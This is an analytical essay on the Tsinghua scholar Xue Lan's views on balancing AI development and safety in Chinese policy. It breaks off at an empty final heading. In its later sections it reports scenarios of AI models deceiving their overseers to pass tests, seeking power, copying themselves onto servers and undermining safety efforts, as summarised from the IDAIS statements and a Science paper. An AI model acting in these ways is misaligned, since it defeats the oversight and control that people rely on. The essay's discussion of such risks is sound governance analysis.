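# Xue Lan on balancing AI development and security

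## Who Xue Lan is and what "development and security" means

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He chairs China's National Expert Committee on Next Generation AI Governance, which advises the government on regulating artificial intelligence. He argues for light rules that the government issues quickly and revises as the technology changes, an approach he calls agile governance. He also co-wrote a 2023 paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. Chinese policy has a stock phrase for these competing aims, "development and security" (发展与安全), in which 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security."

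Xue first trained as an engineer. He has a bachelor's degree from the Changchun Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics and two master's degrees from the State University of New York at Stony Brook, one of them in public administration, according to Brookings, the Washington think tank where he is a nonresident senior fellow. Schwarzman College's biography *薛澜* says he earned his doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. He helped run Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, and became its dean in 2008, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, which is part of Tsinghua, and directs the university's Institute for AI International Governance.

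Xue Lan's research covers innovation policy (how a country gets new technology invented and used), crisis management (what a government does when something goes badly wrong) and global governance. His commitment to both AI development and security may come partly from his work in the first two fields, but he has also had official reasons to support both.

### What an adviser can decide

Xue is a counsellor (参事) of the State Council, China's cabinet. The post lets him advise ministers but gives him no power to make rules. His expert committee has a little more influence because it publishes its own documents. In September 2021 it issued ethical norms for AI through the Ministry of Science and Technology. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the norms as soft law from a single ministry, which did not necessarily represent the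 views of the Communist Party's leaders. Sheehan (2024) writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the country's first two AI-focused regulations over the next year, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

One of the committee's six norms called for AI to remain always under human control. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative that used almost the same words, which Sheehan treats as an echo of the committee's text. The similarity is weak evidence that the committee persuaded anyone, since Party leaders had for years wanted AI to be "controllable" in some sense. But Sheehan also points out that academics have more influence in Chinese policy debates than in American ones, where company executives dominate. Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies,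 and officials consult them when drafting policy. So a person in Xue's position can supply language and arguments early on, but others decide what becomes law and how strictly to enforce it.

The position also makes his own opinions harder to identify. In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, Xue praised the "vision and foresight" of Xi's approach to AI and said that China was leading through action. In the same interview, translated by the English-language newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he called loss of control the most concerning of three kinds of AI risk. His own worry matches the official line here, and readers can't tell from the interview alone how much of the agreement comes from conviction and how much from the setting.

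### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and malfunctions, while security means protection from threats, including threats to the state. Because a Chinese writer can use the word without specifying which is meant, Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

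Translating 安全 as "security" or "safety" can greatly change the meaning of a saying that Chinese policy advisers often repeat, 不发展才是最大的不安全. Sheehan renders it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." This is a claim about national power, that China will be exposed to the United States if it falls behind in AI. With "safety", the saying becomes something like "not developing is the most unsafe course of all". That claim is about accidents and harm, and it is much stranger, since it is not obvious why a country would suffer more AI accidents by building less AI. In October 2026, Caixin used the saying as the headline of *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with the scientist and educator Gong Ke. In the summary below it, Gong holds that nobody should demand absolute 安全 and so stand still, and that engineers should build ethical norms into their designs. "Safety" is the natural reading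 there, so the word changes its sense within a few lines, though a Chinese reader would hardly notice.

In the "security" sense, development can even be part of security. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter that follows Chinese work on AI safety, summarises an essay from a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities. The essay's list of AI risks includes deepfakes, cyberattacks and developing more slowly than other countries. Similarly, two Chinese academics, Liu and Xu (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's plan for global AI security governance and its strategic practice"), count speeding up China's own AI development among the ways China puts its approach to AI 安全 into effect. In texts like these, faster development serves both goals, so it would be a mistake to read "development and security" as a contest between growth and caution.

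### Whether "AI safety" means the same thing in Beijing

Foreign researchers disagree about how much this ambiguity should worry them. In July 2025 Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, warned that Western readers were wrong to think Chinese ideas of AI safety were converging with their own. Some Western observers had taken an AI safety pledge, signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024, as a sign of shared concern about catastrophic risk. Colville compared the pledge with standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025, to which ten of the 17 signatories had contributed. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it at least once a month, and guard against 31 main risks. Some of these risks would look familiar abroad, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining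 national unity.

Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's record instead, and the third named some but also praised the official effort. This small test shows only that companies apply the political rules. A company can censor answers about Uyghurs and still check seriously whether its model helps people make weapons.

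Sheehan, whom Colville names as a believer in convergence, had based his case on other documents. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI 安全. The official English version reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan offers a more literal translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan for a regulator. His main evidence is that the sentence appears in a passage on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while a separate section deals with content from generative AI. He concludes that the leaders had large-scale physical dangers in mind, not censorship, but adds that exactly which dangers remained unclear.

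Later documents fit his reading. According to Concordia AI, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics and financial anomalies, and a draft plan for technical standards from January 2025 proposed work on loss of control. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, vice dean of the AI governance institute that Xue directs, wrote in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety") that the two countries were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. Xiao cited recent public remarks by the heads of leading AI companies in both countries, which are evidence about executives but provide little evidence about the censors.

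Both cases can be right, because they rest on different parts of the Chinese state. The internet regulator uses 安全 largely for political control of model output, and emergency planners use it for disasters. China has added the second concern without giving up the first. Colville's warning therefore applies to anyone who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document and assumes they know what it means. Sheehan's method of reading the text around the phrase is the practical remedy.

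### The formula in official speech

China's AI policy has paired development with some form of restraint since its early days. The State Council's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan put development first, as its title suggests. At a Beijing forum in March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, presented the plan as the basis for merging AI with the whole economy, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（主题发言一）* (2024). Governance developed alongside, and the programme notes for a June 2026 podcast with Xue, by Kuo, in *Agile Governance*, trace a "two-track approach to tech and governance" from the 2017 plan to the present.

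Senior leaders have since argued that development and security help each other. On 21 January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven men on the Party's top committee, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that development and safety do not conflict. He compared AI to a car on a highway, because without working brakes "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". Concordia AI reports that in the same speech he called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi compared AI to a 千里马, a legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*, a commentary on the speech for the state news agency Xinhua, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the formula, which is to coordinate AI development and 安全 and give the two equal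 weight (发展和安全并重). They use 安全 to mean both safety and security, asking for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable and quoting Xi's objection to countries that stretch the idea of national security.

English versions often translate all this as "balance", a word that some Chinese experts dislike. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, said in November 2026 that talk of a balance needs correcting, because development and security should advance together. According to Xing (2026), in *乌镇声音｜曾毅*, his reason was that research has shown a model can become highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. Others accept the word. Yao (2025), a Fudan University researcher, uses it in the title of *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, and Fudan's Chinese summary of the article uses "equal weight" and "balance"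 in the same sentence.

The dispute over the word obscures a disagreement about what must be given up for safety. If Zeng is right about models, safety training does not reduce their capability, and nobody has to choose between the two. But his finding does not cover decisions that take time or money, such as holding back a release until testers have finished. Ding's comparison has the same gap. Good brakes let a driver go faster overall, but braking still slows the car. Neither the car comparison nor the horse comparison covers when to slow down or who decides.

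### Xue's own words

"Balancing development and security" appears in the notes to the June 2026 podcast as Kuo's heading for part of the conversation. Xue himself used a similar pair, innovation and governance, when he explained why the 2021 ethical norms came out at a technology forum. In the Chinese text on Schwarzman College's interview page *薛澜*, he calls them two wheels that together drive AI forward: "一个轮子是创新，一个轮子是治理" ("one wheel is innovation, one wheel is governance"). He said governance is needed because small problems that people ignore pile up into large ones, until the whole of society turns against a technology and it can develop no further.

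By October 2026, Xue was putting this more strongly, writing in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("Global AI governance: its present state and opportunities") that "安全是发展的前提" (safety is the precondition of development) (Xue, 2026). "Safety" is clearly the right translation here, because the next sentence is about keeping AI under human control and preventing its use to design weapons of mass destruction. Elsewhere in the article, he criticises technologically leading countries that treat winning the AI race as a matter of "so-called 'national security'" (国家安全; the inner quotation marks are his), so he too uses 安全 for both safety and security.

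The saying about failing to develop puts development first, and Xue's sentence reverses the order. Official language uses both orders, and a speaker can pick the one that suits the occasion, so Xue's choice isn't dissent. Concordia AI notes that Chen Changsheng, who helped to draft the government's annual work report, had said in March 2025 that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety".

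Vice premiers and state journalists already use this formula, and Xue adds to it partly by making their comparisons more concrete. When an interviewer asked him in August 2026 how to build a "brake" for AI, he suggested red lines in technical standards, modelled on the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Yicai's *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026). In a speech published in July 2026, Xue (2026), in *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, likened today's language models to early car engines, which changed society only once there were roads, traffic lights, driving licences and insurance. He wanted equivalents for AI, including auditing, certification and rules on who is liable when a system fails.

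Xue wants AI rules that work roughly like a traffic code, which officials can amend every year as they learn how people drive. He also wants red lines, but those are useful only if they stay fixed when crossing them becomes profitable. The official formula doesn't help in deciding which risks call for amendable rules and which call for red lines.

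## His case for light and adaptable regulation

Xue's case for rules that officials can amend starts from uncertainty about how technologies will develop. In a 2019 paper on emerging industries, he and Zhao Jing argued that ordinary rule-making fails under such uncertainty. They concluded that the principles of regulation, the state's relations with companies and regulators' tools all had to change, and they called the new approach agile governance.

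The World Economic Forum (2018) had already used the term as the title of a white paper, *Agile Governance*, on policy-making for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Xue took up both phrases in a lecture in Shanghai in October 2019, where he recommended "weak interventions to achieve strong policy effects", according to Tongji University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Agile Governance* (2021). He also gave a historical reason for a new approach. China came late to the earlier industrial revolutions and could limit the damage by studying what had gone wrong elsewhere, but it is among the leaders in some of the new technologies and has nobody ahead to learn from.

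Chinese law was moving in a similar direction. Since January 2020, national regulations on the business environment have directed officials to apply "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎监管) to new technologies and industries. In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* ("The rule-of-law logic of inclusive and prudent regulation in the digital economy"), the legal scholar Liu Quan (2022) explains that the principle gives new kinds of business time to develop and room for trial and error, while the state intervenes in proportion to the public risk. Xue's approach is equally gentle with companies, but he wants some rules in place early.

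### The pacing problem

The pacing problem occurs when a technology changes faster than the rules for it. In his June 2026 interview with Kuo, Xue called AI a unique case. New versions of the most capable models now arrive within months or even weeks, and he could not think of an area of life that AI would not affect, whereas biotechnology affects only certain sectors. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, adds that even developers are very unsure about AI's future risks and uses.

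Xue told Kuo that conscientious regulators normally review all the evidence, draft a comprehensive rule, consult experts and stakeholders, and put the rule through due process. By the time they finish, he said, the technology has changed. Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, made the same point in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), calling the speed of updating the rules the biggest challenge in governing AI.

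However, in his July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology, Xue said that passing a law or setting up a regulatory framework must be rigorous, cautious and deliberate. That is hard to reconcile with advice to act quickly, unless the advice applies mainly to instruments below the level of a statute, as the account of the Chinese system he gave in Washington suggests.

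### Three rules on Capitol Hill

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public meeting on the existential risks of AI. Xue spoke alongside Zeng Yi, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Sanders asked him what China was doing to regulate AI's risks. The transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), published by Xue's own institute, records three rules in his answer:

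- Governments should give up trying to be accurate and comprehensive all the time, and act quickly "even though you may still have some holes here and there". They can update the rules later.
- Governments and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse", with one side hiding problems and the other hunting for them, and deal with risks together.
- Regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests".

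These match the changes in principles, relations and tools that he and Zhao called for in 2019. Xue then described how China had built its system in layers, "learning by doing". The government first issued general principles, then passed foundational laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity. As new kinds of AI appeared, it added narrower regulations, which it updates from time to time. Companies also made voluntary commitments. By this account, the laws can stay fairly stable while officials revise the narrower rules. Xue conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems" but did not name any.

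The exception in the third rule matters a lot, but the three rules include no test for when a danger is clear enough. Xue argues from the premise that nobody can foresee what AI will do. If that is true, a danger may become clear only after it has caused harm. He has separately signed statements calling for red lines for the gravest dangers.

### Five difficulties and what to do about them

Xue had given a longer list of obstacles at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024. He named five, according to the China Development Research Foundation's record of the session: the pace of the technology, the state's and firms' ignorance, the unequal costs of misuse and prevention, overlapping global bodies, and geopolitics.

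His point about ignorance best supports ending the cat-and-mouse game. Companies don't know what most worries the government, he said, and officials don't know what risks the technology may bring, so the two sides sometimes share a "common ignorance" (共同无知). Inspections can't uncover a danger that neither side has recognised. Jia, Zhao and Fu (2023), in *应对不确定性挑战* ("Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty"), find the same common ignorance in the governance of algorithms, and their remedies include joint learning, peer review and repeated revision. But working closely with regulators also gives companies a chance to weaken the rules, as China's e-commerce law shows. Its first draft had eight detailed provisions on data protection, and most of them disappeared after heavy lobbying by technology firms, according to *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024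 article by Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong.

Xue's argument about costs can support either more or less regulation. In the translation by Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he says that misusing AI is cheap, while preventing misuse has a cost "far exceeding the potential harm it might cause". Taken literally, that is a reason to regulate less, since prevention should not cost more than the harm it prevents. But cheap misuse also means that many people can attempt it, and a company that pays for safeguards protects mostly other people. Left alone, companies will therefore spend too little on safeguards, which is a reason for the state to fund them or make companies do so. The comparison also depends on the size of the harm, so a safeguard that is too expensive to use against fake advertisements may be worth its cost against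 an engineered disease.

Xue seems to have drawn the second conclusion. In August 2024 he and Wang Jingyu published *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* ("Cutting-edge Trends in AI Development, Governance Challenges, and Response Strategies"), which lists the same five difficulties. Their first remedy is to invest more in safety. They also recommend better regulation, self-regulation by companies and more international cooperation. The English abstract uses "adopting agile governance practices" where the Chinese one has "improving the regulatory system", so for Xue and Wang agility is a way of strengthening regulation.

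In his 2024 remarks, Xue suggested that AI companies learn about self-regulation from civil aviation and nuclear power. Companies in those industries police themselves, but under regulators who can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor. His examples therefore support self-regulation backed by a strong state, which goes further than nudging companies.

Agile governance can do little about the two international difficulties. Many organisations have a stake in governing AI, Xue said in 2024, but none has authority over the rest, and the Chinese government can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones. Sanders asked him in Washington whether the world had come together against the threat from AI as it had against nuclear war and pandemics. Xue replied that it had tried, including through summits and United Nations bodies, but the efforts were fragmented and not very effective. He blamed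 uncertainty about the risks, the pacing problem and geopolitics.

Sanders then quoted an earlier lecture in which Xue had called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room", and asked how countries could cooperate despite it. Xue answered that it was inaccurate to describe the United States and China as being in an AI race. Most leading companies are American or Chinese today, but a disruptive invention could put another country's companies ahead. In his view, the real race is between companies trying to offer better models at the least risk to society. He proposed that the two governments work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols, and help poorer countries gain access to AI. These proposals need agreement between governments, which neither can get by revising its own rules faster.

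### The generative AI rules of 2023

Xue cited China's measures on generative AI to Sanders as one example of a regulation written in response to a new technology. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. Seven government departments issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. Moving from draft to final text took three months, compared with four for the rules on recommendation algorithms and nine for those on deepfakes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*.

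The final text was much looser than the draft. The main changes, as Zhang and Concordia AI describe them, were these:

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No exemption for research closed to the public | Covers only services open to the public |
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output and training data are true and accurate | Providers must take appropriate measures |
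| Banned output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | No three-month deadline |
| Misbehaving users | Providers must suspend or end service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics | Only illegal acts count, and providers may give a warning or limit functions |
| User data | No profiling of users | No ban on profiling |

The change on accuracy matters most in practice. No provider can guarantee that everything its language model produces is true, so none could have fully met the draft standard. Under the final text, a provider that takes reasonable care can comply even if its model sometimes makes mistakes. The final version also has more language on supporting AI development. The state planning agency and the science ministry were among those that signed it, though neither had signed the two earlier AI regulations.

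Much of this fits Xue's account. The government acted quickly, labelled the measures "interim" and left gaps in them. For instance, the measures forbid infringing intellectual property in training data but do not define infringement. They also allow a warning instead of a suspension, which is close to his third rule.

The example is weaker evidence for learning by doing. Officials loosened the rules before the rules took effect, so they can't have been responding to experience of enforcing them. Zhang thinks the final text was a compromise after hard bargaining between departments, in which those who favoured development gained the advantage. She also points to the economic slump, with youth unemployment above 20 percent in June 2023, and thinks the government wanted to reassure investors. Consultation may also have exposed demands that nobody could meet, but that would show only that the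 government listened to objections. To show that the government learns by doing, Xue would need cases in which officials changed a rule because of how it had worked, preferably including some in which they tightened it.

The state was also strict where it saw political danger or a risk to its control over information. Providers must still uphold "core socialist values". Any service that could sway public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Zhang describes this requirement as a licence and says no other country had one. By January 2024 companies had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval, according to figures she cites from Robin Li, the founder of Baidu. Some of the others may not have needed it, since the rules exempt models that the public can't use. Concordia AI notes that the measures did not address loss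 of control over AI, although the registry and the assessments could help to manage such risks later.

### Whether leniency lets dangers build up

Zhang argues that China's lenient approach could backfire. The government makes AI policy but also invests in the industry, supplies it with data and buys its products, so it has little desire to be strict. Agencies and courts follow the leadership and become lenient too. In November 2023, for example, the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an image that a user had made with an AI system, and the presiding judge said that doing so would encourage people to use AI. The generative AI rules don't cover business applications or research, and the security assessments focus on content. Problems may therefore accumulate until a crisis forces the leadership to step in, and by then the damage may be very hard to reverse. Zhang sees this pattern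 in China's handling of Covid-19, the 2021 energy shortage and the property market.

Those crises come from other fields, so her argument is a warning about what might happen with AI. She did have some evidence of neglect. Drawing on work by Concordia AI, she reported in 2024 that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities.

Xue comes closest to replying to Zhang in the July 2026 interview, where he said that China quickly introduces laws and regulations when a problem emerges. This doesn't answer her worry that by then it may be too late. Elsewhere in the interview his view is nearer to hers. He said that "advance preparation is essential" and that society can't resign itself to being pushed along by the companies that build large models.

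Xue could better defend light penalties from his own principles by arguing that regulators can still learn about problems, because companies may report them more readily if they don't expect a heavy fine. But regulators can't learn from work that nobody has to report to them, so the exemption for research and internal use is a bigger problem for his approach than the mild penalties are.

### The campaign against technology companies

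China's treatment of its internet companies is the hardest case for Xue. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators issued draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with banks. The next day, the authorities halted the financial technology company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Antitrust guidelines followed about a week later, and during 2021 the campaign spread to e-commerce, ride-hailing and private tutoring. In April 2021, the antitrust authority fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. By Zhang's account, the campaign reduced the value of Chinese technology companies by more than a trillion dollars between 2020 and 2022.

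*Agility Over Stability* (Zhang 2021), an earlier article on the campaign, argues that it was severe because regulation had been so lenient before. China's top leaders have great power but little detailed knowledge, so they leave most decisions to specialised agencies. While national policy favoured innovation, the agencies avoided confronting companies. The companies also lobbied hard, and censorship muted public complaints, so little bad news reached the top. When it did, the leaders mobilised the whole bureaucracy at once, with few courts or procedures to restrain it. Zhang compares this to "bang-bang control", an engineering term for a controller that switches abruptly between two states, like a heater that is either off or at full power.

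Kuo's programme notes for the June 2026 interview raise the question of whether the campaign was a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". It was certainly fast, and a defender could also invoke Xue's exception for clear danger to the public. Zhang herself thinks that the campaign restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation, at least in the short term. By Xue's other standards it failed, since the state treated companies as adversaries and punished them heavily. If Zhang is right about the cause, years of nudging can themselves lead to a crackdown, which is a more serious problem for Xue's approach. It would then need stronger penalties for officials to use between a friendly warning and a campaign.

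### Rules that change and companies that plan

Even without a crackdown, a company may hesitate to invest if the rules could change next year. Liu warns that the flexibility of inclusive and prudent regulation easily creates this uncertainty. Zhang similarly argues that the 2023 measures are a weaker promise to investors because they are interim.

Xue has acknowledged part of the problem. In 2024 he said that investors in Chinese AI were too short-sighted, partly because they worried about unstable policy towards capital markets, and he called for a framework that was "predictable, inclusive, prudent, and agile". He did not explain how rules could be both predictable and agile. Liu proposes making the procedure dependable even when the content of the rules changes, with open decision-making, trials of new rules and protection for honest mistakes. In the speech published in July 2026, Xue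 included regulatory sandboxes among the institutions that AI needs. These let companies try out products under supervision before the full rules apply. Yao Xu of Fudan University recommends legislating by "moving fast in small steps", in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026).

Xue's third rule also makes the first easier to accept. Companies can live with rules that change often if an honest failure to keep up brings only a warning. They will see every revision as a threat if such a failure could lead to a ruinous fine or a cancelled share sale. Companies will therefore judge Xue's approach partly by whether they believe the state will keep punishments light, and since November 2020 they have had good reason to doubt it.

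## His case for firm limits on extreme risks

Xue advises governments to nudge companies, but he has also signed documents calling for governments to have the power to stop a company from developing a model. These documents address extreme risks from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. He signed them jointly with others, so they show which demands he was willing to support in public, but his interviews are a better guide to what he would propose himself.

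### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists and governance experts draft joint statements. Xue attended the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and was one of 24 experts who signed the result. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and proposes that no AI system should cross these five lines:

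- Autonomous replication or improvement: copying or improving itself, or creating a system at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- Power seeking: acting to increase its power and influence unduly.
- Weapons: substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: carrying out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
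- Deception: consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The line on deception protects the other four, because regulators depend on tests and a model that hid its abilities could pass them. Most of the lines also contain words, such as "unduly" or "substantially", that somebody has to define in measurable terms. The signatories called for methods of doing so before there is a meaningful risk of a model crossing a line.

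To enforce the lines, governments would register models and training runs (the computing that produces a model) above set thresholds of computing power or capability. Officials could then see the most advanced AI in their country and would have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line. A country would need to pass an international audit of its rules to keep access to global markets. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

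None of this is binding. Executives from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance also signed, but their signatures did not commit their companies to any concrete safety measure, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS, the organisers.

In Venice in September 2024, Xue also signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which would require developers of the most capable models to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross lines like those agreed in Beijing. He attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, and an unofficial copy of the organisers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists him among the signatories of the Shanghai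 statement. That statement warns that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

### What the *Science* paper asks for

Xue wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and 22 others. It first appeared in October 2023 and was published in the journal *Science* in May 2024. They explain how people could lose control of AI, with human extinction as the worst outcome. Developers train a model with a reward signal that only roughly captures what they want, so the model may learn to pursue something else. If it is capable enough, it might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself onto servers around the world and exploit security flaws, and people might be unable to stop it. Companies and armies could also hand over control voluntarily, because checking an AI system's decisions is expensive and their rivals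 may not bother.

Bengio and colleagues ask large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want developers of the most powerful models to present safety cases, as companies in aviation and medical devices already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. Until regulations are complete, they say, companies should publish "if-then" commitments that set out what they will do if they find a specific dangerous capability in a model.

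Xue argues that regulators should make companies report incidents, protect whistleblowers and register key information about their most advanced systems. Regulators should also monitor supercomputer use and give outside auditors full access to a model from the start of development. For future systems that might escape human control, he argues that governments must be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do in important social roles, and halt work on them until adequate protections exist.

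Other parts of the paper resemble agile governance. Bengio and colleagues want regulators who can act swiftly, and they warn against inflexible laws that soon go out of date. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. Regulators would avoid burdening small, predictable models and low-risk academic research with undue bureaucracy. Xue's three rules, however, let officials fill gaps in a regulation later. Bengio and colleagues want governments to write the strict requirements before the danger appears, so that nobody has to argue for them in an emergency.

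Some of these demands are milder in the Chinese translation, which Xue's institute supplied in Tsinghua University's announcement of the paper, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The translation omits whistleblower protection and incident reporting from the list of things regulators should require. The English text calls for governments to be prepared to "license" the development of exceptionally capable systems, but the Chinese uses 管理 ("manage"). The translation also omits a criticism of existing rules for excluding systems still in research and development, a gap also found in China's 2023 measures on generative AI. It keeps the one-third figure and the power to suspend development. The changes may reflect political caution or just loose translation, and there is no sign that Xue made them himself.

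### What Xue says in his own voice

The week after the Beijing meeting, Xue gave an interview to *China Newsweek*, a state-run magazine. According to AI Safety in China's summary, he proposed that countries agree on global bottom lines for AI safety, as they have for civil aviation, and handle the ordinary risks of AI's use in society nationally. He thought agreement was possible because countries have "obvious common interests", such as avoiding loss of control. Aviation is a natural model because an unsafe aircraft can crash in a country that had no part in approving it. But aviation regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, and people might not be able to apply what they learned after a serious loss of control over AI.

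Xue also called for a ban on military applications of AI. This goes further than the Beijing statement, which covers help with designing weapons of mass destruction but not most military AI. Concordia AI judged that his remarks that month were probably his strongest public statements on AI safety so far.

He made a similar proposal at a Beijing roundtable published on 26 March 2024. He said the world should agree "as soon as possible" on a global mechanism for preventing and controlling risks, according to Bit Wise's machine-assisted translation in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024). Governments, companies and research institutions would all have to take part, and he admitted this would not be easy to carry out.

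Xue described the dangers in more detail in his July 2026 *People's Daily* interview, translated by Pekingnology. He said that misuse had already begun to emerge, as had loss of control, the risk that concerned him most, while AI's systemic effects on society were only starting to appear. He noted that people now often describe AI as humanity's partner. When the interviewer remarked that a partnership would mean recognising AI as an agent in its own right, Xue replied that people must keep "ultimate control" over it. He also said that people must never delegate value judgements to AI.

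Xue then mentioned that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue did not say, and he did not call for one. He instead described a fear that AI could begin improving itself continuously without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said.

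This is close to the first of the Beijing red lines, and it also leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Bengio and colleagues noted that developers were already using AI assistants to automate programming, data collection and chip design. An engineer who approves every change an AI system proposes is still involved, but may not understand the changes well enough to reject a bad one.

### What a joint signature shows

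A person can sign a joint statement without agreeing with every number in it. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the Beijing statement, whose figure for safety funding was at least one third, but suggested 10 or 15 percent at the roundtable with Xue later that month. Zhang Ya-Qin, a co-author of the *Science* paper, had called for 10 percent of capital in November 2023, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024).

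Sixth Tone reports that Xue joined a global call for the one-third share that same month. The call was probably an earlier version of the *Science* paper. He gave no figure of his own at the roundtable. He has therefore endorsed the spending target repeatedly, but the global safety minimums are his own proposal.

Commentators can also make Xue sound more like his co-signatories than he is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes him alongside Zeng Yi in its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. Both men were speaking at Senator Sanders's meeting in Washington. Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. MIRI quotes Xue saying only that international efforts are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

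### How light rules and firm limits could fit together

Xue's commitments to flexible rules and firm limits are consistent if they apply to different kinds of harm. If a rule on recommendation algorithms turns out badly, officials can see the damage, amend the rule and perhaps compensate the people affected, so it makes sense to start with a rough rule and improve it. Amending a rule would not undo an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI, so limits on these risks have to exist before the first failure, even if the evidence is incomplete. Xue gives uncertainty about AI as his reason for flexible rules, but it is also a reason for firm limits wherever a mistake would be permanent.

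Much of what he has said fits this division. In 2024 he separated global bottom lines from ordinary social risks, and when he advised against heavy punishment in Washington, he made an exception for clear danger to the public. In July 2026 he said past experience is no guide to the new problems AI creates. That is hard to reconcile with "learning by doing" unless some problems need a different method.

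His remark at the China Development Forum that prevention costs far more than the possible harm fits less well with the view of Bengio and colleagues that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early. Both could be right if Xue was thinking only of everyday misuse, but the China Development Research Foundation's summary doesn't limit his remark to that.

### Who decides which harms are irreversible

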